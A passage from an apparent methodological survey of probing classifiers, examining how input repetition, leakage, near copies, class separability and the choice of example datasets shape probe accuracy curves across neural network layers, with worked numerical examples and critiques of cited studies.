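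Whole sentences rarely repeat, so researchers need proxies. They can calculate the entropy of the word frequencies, the share of items that repeat, or the compressibility of the data, which is how much its regularities can shorten its description. The ideal measure of the shortened description is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates the dataset. Nobody can compute this in general, so researchers usually compress the file with a program such as gzip and measure its size instead.

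In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) built datasets that show how these proxies differ. Their sentences all follow one 17-word pattern, with slots filled from lists of 50 words. Each sentence in the most varied version has 12 independent word choices. In the least varied version, they tied the slots together in groups of four, leaving three independent choices. The table compares samples of 10,000 sentences, assuming that one word in each group fixes the other three.

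| Measure | 12 independent choices | 3 independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the process that generates a sentence | 68 bits | 17 bits |
| Input entropy from counts | 13.3 bits | 13.2 bits |
| Sentences with an exact copy in the sample | 0% | about 8% |
| Entropy of word frequencies | same | same |
| Compressed file size | larger | smaller |

Input entropy calculated from counts barely changes, because most sentences are still distinct. The entropy of word frequencies doesn't change at all, because it doesn't depend on which words occur together. Compressed size does change, but only through patterns of characters. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, the compressed files grew, even though the text had lost its grammar and meaning. gzip also searches only the previous 32 kilobytes for repeats, so it encodes a copy from much earlier in the file as new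 text.

The share of repeated items depends on what counts as an item. In a typical part-of-speech dataset, nearly every test sentence is new but most of its words also occur in the training sentences. Exact matching also treats two sentences that differ by one word as unrelated. *X-Factor* (Couch, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure that allows for partial similarity and gives the effective number of distinct examples. Using it requires choosing how to calculate similarity, though, and two images with similar pixels may still have quite different activations in a given layer.

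These measures also leave out the labels, which determine whether repetition helps a probe. If a word appears 500 times with a random label each time, there is nothing useful to memorise.

### The probe as a lookup table

Suppose a layer preserves only the identity of each input. A probe can still learn which label goes with which input, and it will be right whenever those inputs reappear in the test set. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, give the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" without using anything about the word's role in the sentence.

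A small model shows how input entropy affects such a probe. Take K equally common inputs, each with a fixed yes/no label chosen at random, and n training examples. The chance that a test input also appeared in training is

1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

The probe is right on those inputs and gets half of the others right by guessing. The results below are for 5,000 training examples.

| Distinct inputs | Input entropy | Test inputs seen in training | Accuracy of lookup |
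|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 99% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 39% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 5% | 52% |

All three rows have the same number of examples and the same class balance, and the layer doesn't represent a concept in any of them. The score falls from nearly perfect to near chance only because the inputs become more varied.

A real probe can fall short of a complete lookup table, partly because a linear probe needs activations with enough dimensions to separate the inputs. In *The Lazy Encoder*, Bisazza and Tump (2018) measured how close probes come in networks that translate from French by assigning a meaningless yes/no feature to a random half of the vocabulary. They trained the probes on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each word in the network. A linear probe predicted the feature with 86% accuracy and a non-linear one with 98%. Every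 occurrence of a word has the same embedding, so most test examples were exact copies of training examples.

Bisazza and Tump then split the vocabulary in two, trained probes on words from one half and tested them on words from the other. Probes for tense, number and gender did no better than the majority baseline on the embeddings, but they clearly beat it on the network's top layer, where the activations also depend on the surrounding words. Bisazza and Tump had excluded words with more than one possible value for a feature, so a lookup table would have been right on every word it contained. With an ordinary split, the embeddings could therefore have seemed to encode these features as well as the top layer does.

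Lookup is less accurate when a word can have several labels. Suppose that 90% of the tokens (occurrences of words) in a dataset belong to words that always have the same tag. The other 10% belong to words that have one tag 60% of the time and another tag 40% of the time. If the training set covers every word, a table that gives each word its most common tag has an accuracy of

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 60% = 96%.

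A probe could reach 100% on a layer that also represented the context perfectly, only 4 points higher. On the ambiguous words alone, the difference would be 40 points. Overall accuracy can therefore stay nearly flat across layers even when the network's use of context changes a lot.

In this example, knowing the word leaves only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the tag. If the tags have an entropy of 3 bits, word identity provides 2.9 of them. A layer that identifies the word "walk" therefore does hold information about its likely tag, but this doesn't show that the layer has a general category of verbs that would extend to words the probe has never seen.

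### Seen and unseen words

Testing only on new words would rule out lookup, but words missing from a large training set are mostly rare, so they don't represent the language well. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) avoids this problem by splitting the training sentences at random into two halves and training the probe on only one. "Seen" words occur only in that half, and "unseen" words occur only in the other. Because the split is random, the two groups should be equally difficult, so a consistent gap in accuracy between them points to memorisation.

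The experiment used a network that translates Czech into English. The table shows how accurately linear probes predict part of speech from the word embeddings and from the output of the encoder, the part of the network that processes the Czech sentence. Each figure is an average over 10 random splits.

| Training sentences | Embeddings, seen words | Embeddings, unseen words | Encoder output, seen words | Encoder output, unseen words |
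|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.5% | 74.3% | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| 500 | 97.6% | 80.5% | 93.9% | 92.8% |
| 5,000 | 96.2% | 84.7% | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 95.8% | 95.9% |

With 500 training sentences, the probe scores about 4 points higher on the embeddings than on the encoder output for words it saw in training, but about 12 points lower for unseen words. A researcher whose test set mostly repeats her training words might therefore conclude that the network loses information about parts of speech between these layers, but she would conclude the opposite if she tested on new words.

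Lookup is harder on the encoder output, where a word has different activations in each sentence, but it is still possible, especially for a more powerful probe. With 30,000 training sentences, a small neural network was 1.6 points more accurate on seen words than on unseen ones, while the linear probe was equally accurate on both.

The method mainly measures lookup for uncommon words, because a frequent word almost always occurs in both halves. A word that occurs in m training sentences has a chance of about (1/2)ᵐ of counting as unseen, which is about one in a thousand when m is 10. This may also explain part of the narrowing gap in the table. With 30,000 training sentences, most of the words that qualify as seen occur only once or twice in training, so the probe has few examples from which to memorise them.

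### Repeated items in 17 datasets

Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 datasets covering 10 tasks, from tagging single words to classifying the relation between two phrases. To measure repetition, they defined three rules for answering test items without knowledge of grammar.

- Mem-Exact covers test items that appear in the training data with only one label.
- Mem-Freq covers test items that appear in the training data, possibly with several labels, and can be classified correctly from how often each label occurred.
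- Mem-Uniform is a baseline that picks labels at random, all with the same probability.

Mem-Exact covers 89.73% of the test items in EWT-PoS, a part-of-speech dataset of English web text, and 98.06% in OntoNotes-PoS, another part-of-speech dataset. It covers only 3.35% in SemEval, where the items are pairs of nouns, which repeat much less often than single words.

These figures don't quite fit the definitions. If an item has only one label in the training data, its label frequencies give the same answer, so Mem-Freq should cover nearly everything that Mem-Exact gets right, but it covers only 42.85% of EWT-PoS. The 89.73% is therefore better read as a sign of heavy overlap than as the exact share of words with a single label.

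Next, they trained probes on the top layers of BERT and RoBERTa and of untrained versions of both. They scored each probe on the full test set and again after removing the items covered by one of the rules. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes after the Mem-Exact items were removed, with the drop in brackets as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Dataset | Mem-Exact overlap | BERT, pretrained | BERT, untrained | RoBERTa, pretrained | RoBERTa, untrained |
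|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWT, part of speech | 89.7% | 79.7% (15.5%) | 25.9% (59.2%) | 83.7% (12.4%) | 24.6% (60.4%) |
| OntoNotes, part of speech | 98.1% | 81.6% (15.5%) | 17.4% (71.9%) | 83.3% (14.9%) | 17.3% (71.7%) |
| CoNLL-2003, names | 86.9% | 88.0% (9.2%) | 54.3% (34.5%) | 88.7% (8.6%) | 54.4% (34.1%) |
| Penn Treebank, type of grammatical link | 62.2% | 78.6% (9.2%) | 33.6% (36.1%) | 79.2% (9.4%) | 33.0% (36.8%) |
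| EWT, whether two words are linked | 42.4% | 66.5% (4.5%) | 62.7% (5.7%) | 67.7% (6.6%) | 63.6% (5.6%) |
| SemEval, relation between nouns | 3.4% | 55.1% (1.9%) | 22.4% (0.8%) | 50.9% (1.4%) | 24.4% (0.5%) |

By their count, the untrained networks had the larger drop on 11 of the 17 datasets, and on 8 of those the two drops differed by more than 100%. Four of the six exceptions were datasets where Mem-Exact covered a fairly small share of the items. Removing the Mem-Freq items had a weaker effect in the same direction. On EWT-PoS, for example, the linear probe lost 2.5% of its accuracy on pretrained BERT and 17.7% on untrained BERT.

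Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that probes on untrained networks rely on memorisation more than probes on pretrained ones do. They also concluded that dataset biases largely explain why earlier studies often found similar scores for the two kinds of network.

### What the filter can show

The filter removes the items that lookup gets right, so it necessarily lowers a lookup table's score. In the example with 96% accuracy, removing the words that always have the same tag would leave only the ambiguous ones, on which lookup scores 60%. Probe scores for untrained networks dropped by a large amount, as one would expect if those probes relied on lookup.

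The small drops for pretrained networks don't show that their probes relied less on lookup. Suppose a probe on pretrained BERT answered every repeated item in EWT-PoS by lookup and used information about grammar only for the rest. If 89.73% of the items were repeats, and the probe got all of those and 79.74% of the others right, its original accuracy would be 97.9%. Removing the repeats would then lower its accuracy by 18.6%, more than the 15.5% that Ray Choudhury and Kalra measured. On repeated items, lookup and a good knowledge of grammar mostly give the same answers, so this experiment can't be used to distinguish them.

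Percentage drops also make the contrast look larger than it is in points. The drops and filtered scores imply original EWT-PoS accuracies of about 94% for pretrained BERT and 63% for untrained BERT, so the pretrained network lost 15 points and the untrained one lost 38. The untrained network's drop is about two and a half times as large in points, but nearly four times as large in percentage terms.

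Even the probes on untrained networks fell well short of complete lookup tables. If the filter removed 89.73% of EWT-PoS, then the linear probe on untrained BERT had correctly labelled only about 68% of the removed items, and the small neural network about 79%. The top layer of an untrained network still mixes each word with its neighbours, which may make the word harder to identify.

The filtered scores are stronger evidence than the drops. If the filter worked as defined, the remaining items are words that never appeared in training and words that appeared with several labels. A lookup table has no entry for the new words and can't use context to choose between labels for the others. On these items, the linear probe is right 79.7% of the time on pretrained BERT and 25.9% on untrained BERT. The pretrained top layer must therefore contain information that extends to new words or distinguishes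 between uses of the same word. The full test set already showed a gap of 31 points between the networks, and the filter widened it to about 54.

Repetition also doesn't explain the cases where pretrained and untrained BERT have similar scores. In the task of deciding whether two words in the EWT data are linked, the gap between them with linear probes was about 3 points before filtering and 4 points afterwards. With a small neural network as the probe, the gap fell from about 7.4 points to 6.6. If repetition had been hiding a large difference, removing the repeated items should have exposed it. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also use their results to argue that probes based on description length may be unnecessary, but that is a separate question about controls on the labels.

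They probed only the top layer, so their experiment doesn't show how repetition changes a curve across layers.

### Templates and near copies

A filter for exact repeats doesn't catch near copies, which are common in datasets built from templates. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) combines short sentence frames with professions, traits and activities to make 340 contexts. It adds pairs of contrasting words, such as "man" and "woman", to produce 680 labelled sentences for each type of bias. If all 680 are different, they have the maximum input entropy of 9.4 bits. But each context appears in two of them, and only eight pairs of words determine the labels.

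A random split separates many of these pairs. If a test sentence has m near copies in the dataset and 80% of the examples go into the training set, the chance that at least one copy is in the training set is about 1 − 0.2ᵐ, which is 80% for one copy and over 99% for three. This is called leakage because the training set contains information about particular test items that wouldn't be available for new inputs.

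Leakage raises the score if the copies have the same label, but can push it below chance if they have opposite labels. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports an example from NQ-Swap, a dataset for studying conflicts between a passage and what a language model has learned. Each example has one version with the original answer in the passage and another with a false answer swapped in. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, so the probe had been trained on a near copy of the test item with the opposite label. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its accuracy was 24.4%. When Yen kept both versions on the same side of the split, accuracy rose to 56%. A reader who didn't know about the pairs might take the 24.4% as evidence of something unusual in layer 8.

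The bias study kept each context, and both sentences of each pair, on one side of the split, but the same contrasting words could still appear on both sides. If "man" and "woman" occur in both the training and test sentences, a probe can succeed by learning a short list of words. This isn't a problem for the claim that the layer distinguishes those words, but a claim that it has a general representation of gender needs a test on words the probe hasn't seen.

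Templates can also tie the label to an irrelevant feature. Couch and colleagues illustrate this with a possibly apocryphal story about a classifier trained to find tanks in photographs. Clouds appeared in every training photograph with a tank and in no others. If tanks and clouds had each appeared in half the photographs, independently of each other, the two properties together would have had an entropy of 2 bits. In the story they have only 1 bit, because each determines the other, so a classifier can label every training photograph correctly by looking for clouds. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't help, and a random split wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test photographs would follow the same pattern.

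Near copies also arise without templates. Consecutive positions in a chess game differ by one move, so removing exact duplicates, as McGrath and colleagues did, leaves these near copies in the data. Neighbouring tokens in a text share almost all their context. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, where they gave language models long sequences of letters generated by simple random processes with hidden states. They trained linear probes to recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after each letter. For each sequence, they trained on a random 20% of the last 5,000 positions and tested on the other 80%. With that split, about nine in ten test positions have a training position within five letters.

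The probes fitted well, with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99 across processes and models. To check for leakage, Balcells and colleagues also tried splitting the data into continuous blocks and testing on entirely new sequences. The results were similar, except for one family of processes at high values of its main parameter. Leakage therefore doesn't always inflate scores much, but it can affect some conditions more than others and so distort comparisons between them.

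Repetition also makes a score look more precise than it is. With 1,000 independent test items, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the 1,000 items are really 100 inputs repeated 10 times with identical activations and labels, the standard error is 4 points.

### Changing the inputs directly

The cleanest test would vary only how repetitive the inputs are, keep the network, concept, number of examples and class balance fixed, and probe every layer. The available evidence is less direct, because the experiments that vary input entropy and report results by layer measure properties of the activations rather than probe accuracy.

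*Layer by Layer* (2025) did this with Pythia-410M, a small language model. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) describes how to construct such inputs from Wikipedia text. To make a passage more repetitive, it replaces each token, with probability p, by another token from the same passage. To make it more random, it draws the replacements from the model's whole vocabulary. For each layer, *Layer by Layer* measured how evenly the activations of a passage's tokens spread over different directions. If λᵢ is the share of their total squared size that lies along direction i, this entropy is

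−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ.

The directions are the principal components of the activations, computed without first subtracting the mean. The measure is low if a few directions account for nearly everything and high if many contribute equally.

More repetition sharply reduced this entropy in the middle layers, while random tokens raised it mainly in the first few. Changing the inputs can therefore affect some layers much more than others, which could change the shape of a probe's curve. The direction of that change is hard to predict, because a layer with less varied activations may have lost information about the concept or discarded variation that made the concept harder to detect. The experiment varied repetition within a passage, whereas lookup depends on repetition between the training and test examples.

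Lee and colleagues varied compressibility across a whole dataset while holding word frequencies fixed. The more varied sentences produced activations that occupied more dimensions at every layer, but this study didn't measure probe accuracy either.

Couch and colleagues did measure accuracy, but for classifiers trained on raw images. They made 2,500 class-balanced training sets in five sizes from a collection of handwritten digits, and trained 10 types of classifier on each. When they chose the images at random, the type of classifier and the size of the training set generally explained more than 98% of the variation in performance. When they chose images by how much they resembled one another or the average image of a digit, those two factors explained only 59% to 83%, excluding one very simple classifier. Training sets that were bad for one type of classifier also tended to be bad for the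 others. This suggests that probes trained on two random samples from the same source should score similarly, but that a probe trained on a curated or template-generated dataset may score differently, even if the dataset's size and class balance match.

For word-level concepts, comparing seen and unseen words best indicates how repetition changes a curve across layers. To look up a word's label, a probe needs to identify the word. Word identity is explicit in the embeddings, and *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found that it is generally harder for a linear probe to recover later in a network. Repeated words should therefore raise the scores of early layers most, flattening a rising curve or even making it fall. The Czech results fit this prediction, but they come from only two layers of one translation network.

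## How does a concept's separability shape the curve across layers?

Even when a probing dataset has classes of equal size and no repeated inputs, the choice of examples can make a concept look easy or hard to find. Suppose two researchers probe the same language model for sarcasm. One uses headlines from a satirical newspaper and a serious one, and the other uses remarks that readers can't agree are sarcastic. The second researcher will probably get lower scores in every layer, and the curve of her scores across layers may have a different shape.

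### What "separable" can mean

Separability in the raw input is how well a classifier could tell the classes apart before the network processes the data, so it depends only on the dataset. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) measured it for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by comparing images pixel by pixel. On average, about 78% of an image's nearest neighbours showed the same digit. Shrinking each digit by a random factor and moving it to a random place in the picture lowered that share to about 17%, even though a person could still read every digit.

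Linear separability in a layer is how well a flat boundary divides the classes there. The toy network's first layer holds two numbers, a and b, which determine whether they match, but no flat boundary divides the matches from the mismatches. Even when a good flat boundary exists, the direction joining the two class averages may not reveal it. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) looked for an animal's sex in the layers of an image model. Two kinds of trained linear probe agreed closely, but the direction joining the class averages did substantially worse, with an AUROC of 0.77 at best. A trained probe can give less weight to activations that vary a lot for other reasons, which isn't possible using the averages alone.

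The margin is the width of the empty strip between two classes that a flat boundary separates completely. Two layers can both give 100% accuracy but have very different margins. Because the examples closest to the boundary determine the margin, it tends to shrink as the dataset grows. For two bell curves on a line with a separation of Δ = 6, the expected gap between the highest negative and the lowest positive is about 1 with 100 examples per class. With 1,000 per class, the samples usually overlap, so there is no margin.

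### Clear cases and borderline cases

The bell-curve model shows how much the choice of examples matters. Suppose readers rate the sarcasm of headlines from 0 to 3, and the researcher counts a rating of 2 or 3 as positive. In one layer, the activation along the probe's direction equals the rating plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher can fill her probing dataset with any of these headlines, as long as the two classes are the same size.

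| Ratings in the dataset | Separation Δ | Best accuracy | Information in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0 and 3 | 3 | 93% | 0.76 bits |
| All four, equally common | 1.8 | 81% | 0.42 bits |
| Only 1 and 2 | 1 | 69% | 0.16 bits |

The clear cases give almost five times as much information as the borderline ones, in a layer that hasn't changed.

Now suppose that the random variation halves in the next layer and falls to a third of its original size in the layer after that. These are the best accuracies:

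| Layer | Only 0 and 3 | All four ratings | Only 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93.3% | 81.2% | 69.1% |
| Second | 99.9% | 92.0% | 84.1% |
| Third | 100.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |

With clear cases, the curve starts high and has almost no room to rise, so the network seems to recognise sarcasm from the earliest layers. With borderline cases, the curve climbs 24 points, and sarcasm seems to emerge gradually.

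A probe trained on clear cases can also mislead when applied to doubtful ones. In this model, its boundary of 1.5 is correct for both, but its log odds grow three times too fast for ratings of 1 and 2. It would still classify 69% of those headlines correctly, but its apparent information would be −0.11 bits, although the layer holds 0.16 bits.

Researchers still have good reasons to prefer clear examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers can only probe for concepts they have defined precisely enough to label, and that even Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains without labels, needs clear positive and negative cases. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) follows this approach with datasets of 8,296 to 15,350 examples for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. The concept should be present in every positive example and absent from every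 negative one. A high score on such data supports the claim that a layer separates plain cases of envy from its absence, but provides little evidence about how the layer treats mild or ambiguous envy.

### Snakes and spatial frequencies

Curves across layers often have one of three shapes. A curve is flat and high if the concept is already easy to read from the input, as a sentence's language is from its spelling. It rises if the network makes the concept progressively easier to read, and it peaks in the middle if later layers make it harder again.

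Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, found both a curve that rises across the layers and one that peaks in the middle layers in ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They trained it on a tenth of the ImageNet photographs and probed it for two concepts.

For snakes, the positives came from ImageNet's 17 snake categories, and the negatives were an equal number of other photographs chosen at random. There were 4,374 training images and 170 validation images. Accuracy rose steadily with depth.

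The other concept was a "high-low frequency" pattern, where an area of fine detail borders a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and comparatively low in the first and last ones.

Konz and colleagues suggest that snakes become easier to detect with depth because the network was trained to classify those categories, and that later layers absorb the frequency pattern into concepts closer to the categories. Both explanations are plausible, but their choice of positive examples may also have contributed to the frequency pattern's peak in the middle layers. They took the 0.001% of ImageNet images that most strongly activated certain neurons in an intermediate layer of another image classifier, InceptionV1. They needed this strict threshold to find images that clearly showed the pattern. If the middle layers of both networks respond to similar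 things, this procedure selects images in which the pattern is especially easy for a middle layer to detect.

The frequency curve is also noisy, because the validation set had only 20 images. Each image changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points, and the standard error at 80% accuracy is about 9 points. The published error bands show the variation between five trained networks, all tested on the same images, so they don't include the uncertainty from having so few images.

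Konz and colleagues worried that the probes might only be detecting edges, so they replaced the random negatives with images that strongly activated boundary and curve detectors in InceptionV1. The probes were still about 75% to 90% accurate. They did best in the second of the network's four blocks, whereas in the original test accuracy fell only after the third. The peak may have moved because the negatives changed, although 20 images are too few to establish this.

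The choice of negatives probably matters for the snake probes too. Konz and colleagues estimated which of the network's own training images had most influenced each probe. These images had textures typical of snakes for an early block, and showed whole snakes for deeper layers. A probe that relies on texture does well when the negatives are random photographs. If the negatives were things with similar textures, such as lizards and woven baskets, probes on the early layers would probably do worse, and the curve would rise more steeply.

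### One concept, three curves

Researchers often take the depth at which a probe succeeds as a sign of how complex the concept is. For *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024), Jin, Yu and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of nine language models, using nine datasets with yes/no labels. They conclude that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. The table shows the probes' accuracy on six of the datasets for LLaMA-2 13B, a 40-layer model from Meta.

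| Dataset | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | 67% depth | 83% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (is the statement true?) | 48.1% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Counterfact (is the statement true?) | 48.6% | 76.3% | 81.2% | 77.6% | 76.8% | 76.0% |
| CommonClaim (is the statement true?) | 74.1% | 73.3% | 75.8% | 75.1% | 74.1% | 75.0% |
| HateEval (is the tweet hateful?) | 71.9% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.2% | 83.5% |
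| StrategyQA (questions that need several steps) | 56.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% | 71.6% | 71.0% | 69.3% |
| Coinflip (is the coin still heads up?) | 47.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% | 79.5% | 70.0% | 64.5% |

The first three datasets all label statements as true or false. If truth is the concept, then a single concept produces a sharp early rise, a slower and lower rise, and a flat line. Jin and colleagues class Cities and CommonClaim as easy and Counterfact as complex. Yet their appendix gives "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as a true example from both Cities and Counterfact. This may be a slip, but the false examples are also similar, with one putting the Polish city of Lodz in the Dominican Republic and the other putting Kanata South Ward in Wisconsin. The deeper, lower curve for Counterfact may therefore be due more to obscure facts than to a more complex concept.

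The accuracy line for CommonClaim is flat for another reason. Class imbalance hides the change between layers. Jin and colleagues take the flat line as evidence that the models have already understood the task in shallow layers, but the first-layer probe has an F1 score of only 0.03, so it almost always gives the majority answer. By the middle of the network, F1 has risen to 0.52 and AUROC has gone from 0.62 to 0.75. In one of the nine models, Gemma-2B, accuracy rose from 58% to 67%. Its first-layer probe had an F1 of 0.58 on the same dataset, which suggests a different class balance or weighting.

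Jin and colleagues also ranked the datasets by how well three chat models answered the questions directly. CommonClaim was the second hardest, with an average accuracy of 65%, which is hard to reconcile with its place among the easy tasks.

The paper's summary measures also depend on where a curve begins. The "jumping point" is the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. That requires a gain of 5 points from 50% accuracy, but 7.4 points from 74%. The "converging point" is meant to mark where accuracy levels off. As printed, its formula gives the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%, which for a flat curve would be at the end of the network. Yet the paper reports early converging points for flat curves, so the published values were probably calculated with a different rule.

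One test changed only the inputs, adding "aaa" or "bbb" at random to the start of each film review or headline, regardless of its label. With this change, accuracy in Gemma-2B levelled off in later layers. The added letters don't make sentiment a more complex concept, so complexity can't explain the change in accuracy.

These problems don't make the idea of concept depth useless. Coinflip requires the model to keep track of several flips, and it is hard to see how a first layer could do that. Its peak in the middle layers is also large compared with the noise. Accuracy falls by 18 points between the middle and the end of the network, while the standard error is roughly 3 to 5 points because the dataset has only 500 examples. This raises the question of why a concept should become harder to read after the network has made it easy.

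### Why a linear probe can peak in the middle

Because of the data processing inequality, a rise in the probe's score usually reflects a change in the form of the information. A fall may occur because the layer has lost information about the concept or because it has kept the information in a form that a linear probe can't use.

A small change to the toy network illustrates the first cause. Suppose its second layer holds two numbers, max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b). Their sum is 2 when a and b match and 0 when they don't, so a linear probe reaches 1 bit. If a third layer passes on only the first number, the probe sees 2 when a and b are both +1 and 0 otherwise. A 0 leaves the label uncertain, so 0.31 bits of information about the label remain.

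| Layer | Information in the layer | Linear probe's best apparent information |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Second | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Third | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |

The linear probe's curve peaks in the middle layers even though the true information never rises. Choi and colleagues explain middle peaks by the same two opposing trends, with information declining while the classes become easier to separate linearly.

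In Choi and colleagues' speech experiments, most of the decline came from the second cause. The peak also depended heavily on the labels. In the same network, the linear probe's estimate peaked in the middle layers for words but not for speech sounds. The researchers cut recordings in six languages into single words or single sounds and averaged each clip's activations over time. After removing rare labels, they had 76 words and 99 sounds.

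They suspected task difficulty made the difference, so they varied the minimum number of examples a word needed to stay in the dataset. As they raised this minimum, the middle peak flattened. When they retrained all the later layers as the probe, the estimates stayed at roughly the same share of the label entropy.

This is direct evidence that the probing dataset can create or remove a middle peak. It doesn't show which property of the dataset is responsible, because a higher minimum simultaneously leaves fewer words to tell apart, makes the classes more equal and gives each word more examples.

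Retraining the later layers is one way to find out whether a falling curve reflects lost information. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead trains a decoder to reconstruct a single layer's input from its output. This needs no labels, and any failure points to that layer rather than earlier ones. But a layer can discard most of its input and still keep the concept, so a poor reconstruction alone doesn't explain a falling probe curve.

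### A bound based on the margin

People often call the layer with the highest probe accuracy "good" without saying what that means. Choi and colleagues propose the margin as a definition. Their theorem covers two equally common classes that a flat boundary separates perfectly. If the margin is d, they claim that a linear probe's estimate of the information differs from the true value by less than

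e^(−d).

The result is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. A margin of 1 limits the error to 0.53 bits, a margin of 3 to 0.07 bits, and a margin of 5 to 0.01 bits.

Their printed proof has a faulty step. In estimating information, it takes the average of e^T, where T is the probe's score for the correct label, to be no larger than e raised to the average of T. The exponential function is convex, so the inequality goes the other way.

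The bound does hold for apparent information, by a shorter argument. Let s(x) = w·x + b be a linear score that is above d/2 for every positive and below −d/2 for every negative. Take 2s(x) as the log odds. Then the correct label has log odds greater than d on every example, so the probe's log loss is always below

ln(1 + e^(−d)) < e^(−d).

Because the classes are perfectly separable, the layer's information about the label equals the label's full entropy. The probe's estimate of that information is therefore too low by exactly its log loss, which is less than e^(−d).

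But d is measured in units of the score. Multiplying w and b by 10 makes d ten times as large without moving the boundary. Larger multipliers can bring the bound as close to zero as we like, so any layer with even a tiny gap between the classes would appear as good as any other.

To compare layers, she has to limit the size of the weights. Let γ be the width of the gap measured in the activations themselves, and let the length of w be at most B. The largest possible d is then Bγ, and the bound becomes

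e^(−Bγ).

With γ = 0.5, this is 0.53 bits for B = 2 and 0.01 bits for B = 10. In practice, a penalty on large weights or early stopping sets the limit. A wider gap then does help, because the probe can make confident predictions with smaller weights.

The activations also need a common scale. If one layer's activations are ten times as large as another's but otherwise identical, its γ is ten times as large even though both layers contain the same information. Even on a common scale, γ depends on the examples. Dropping borderline cases widens the gap, so a researcher can raise a layer's "goodness" by changing only the dataset.

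### The same concepts in two image collections

The choice of examples affects how well a probe works, and it can also change what the probe finds. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained it with two collections of images in which people had labelled the objects, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

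One method fits a simple model that predicts the network's answer from the labelled objects. With ADE20k, the most important objects for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink, while with Pascal they were a plaything and a road. Another method names the concept that each neuron responds to most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from the two collections, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

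In the comparison closest to probing, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained two linear classifiers for each of 32 concepts, one on ADE20k and one on Pascal, and compared the directions of their weights. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept was only 0.087, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

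Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is differences between the collections, such as how common each object is. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. In the bell-curve model, though, class balance changes only the probe's constant, not its direction, so a likelier cause is what appears alongside the object. If most dogs in one collection are on grass and most dogs in the other are on sofas, one probe can use grass and the other can use sofas.

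Some of the difference could also be noise. When many activations carry overlapping information, quite different weights can work equally well, and two probes trained on random halves of the same collection may not agree closely either. The similarity between two such probes would be the right baseline for judging 0.087. A low similarity therefore doesn't show that the layer represents "dog" in two separate ways, but it is a reason not to treat one probe's weights as the network's direction for "dog". Konz and colleagues ran into this problem in practice when they first tried concepts from Broden, a larger collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and found that the probes didn't work well on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

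Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the common assumption that a network first recognises simple things, such as a bed, and then uses them to recognise a bedroom. They trained linear classifiers to detect the Broden concepts from the features of an ImageNet network, and scored the classifiers by average precision, adjusted to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were supposed to explain. For a collection of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for features of the birds and 65.9% for the species. The five most important concepts for bathrooms, including the toilet and the bathtub, were all harder to detect than the bathroom itself.

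This is a reason to doubt explanations of the form "it's a bathroom because there is a bathtub". It is weaker evidence about the order in which a network builds its concepts. The scene scores came from a network trained to recognise scenes, whereas the concept scores came from a linear classifier on fixed features. Features from a scene network gave similar results, though. A cup can also be hard to detect because it fills a tiny part of the picture. Using close-ups to probe each layer for cups would probably raise the whole curve.

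Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. That makes sense for explaining the network's everyday behaviour, but they admit that few large collections have the necessary labels.

### Choosing a layer

Many studies probe every layer and report the best score, which exaggerates accuracy when the test set is small. Suppose 40 layers have the same true accuracy and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the highest-scoring layer would look almost 9 points better than it is. Errors in neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real bias is smaller, but researchers should still choose the layer on one set of examples and report its accuracy on another.

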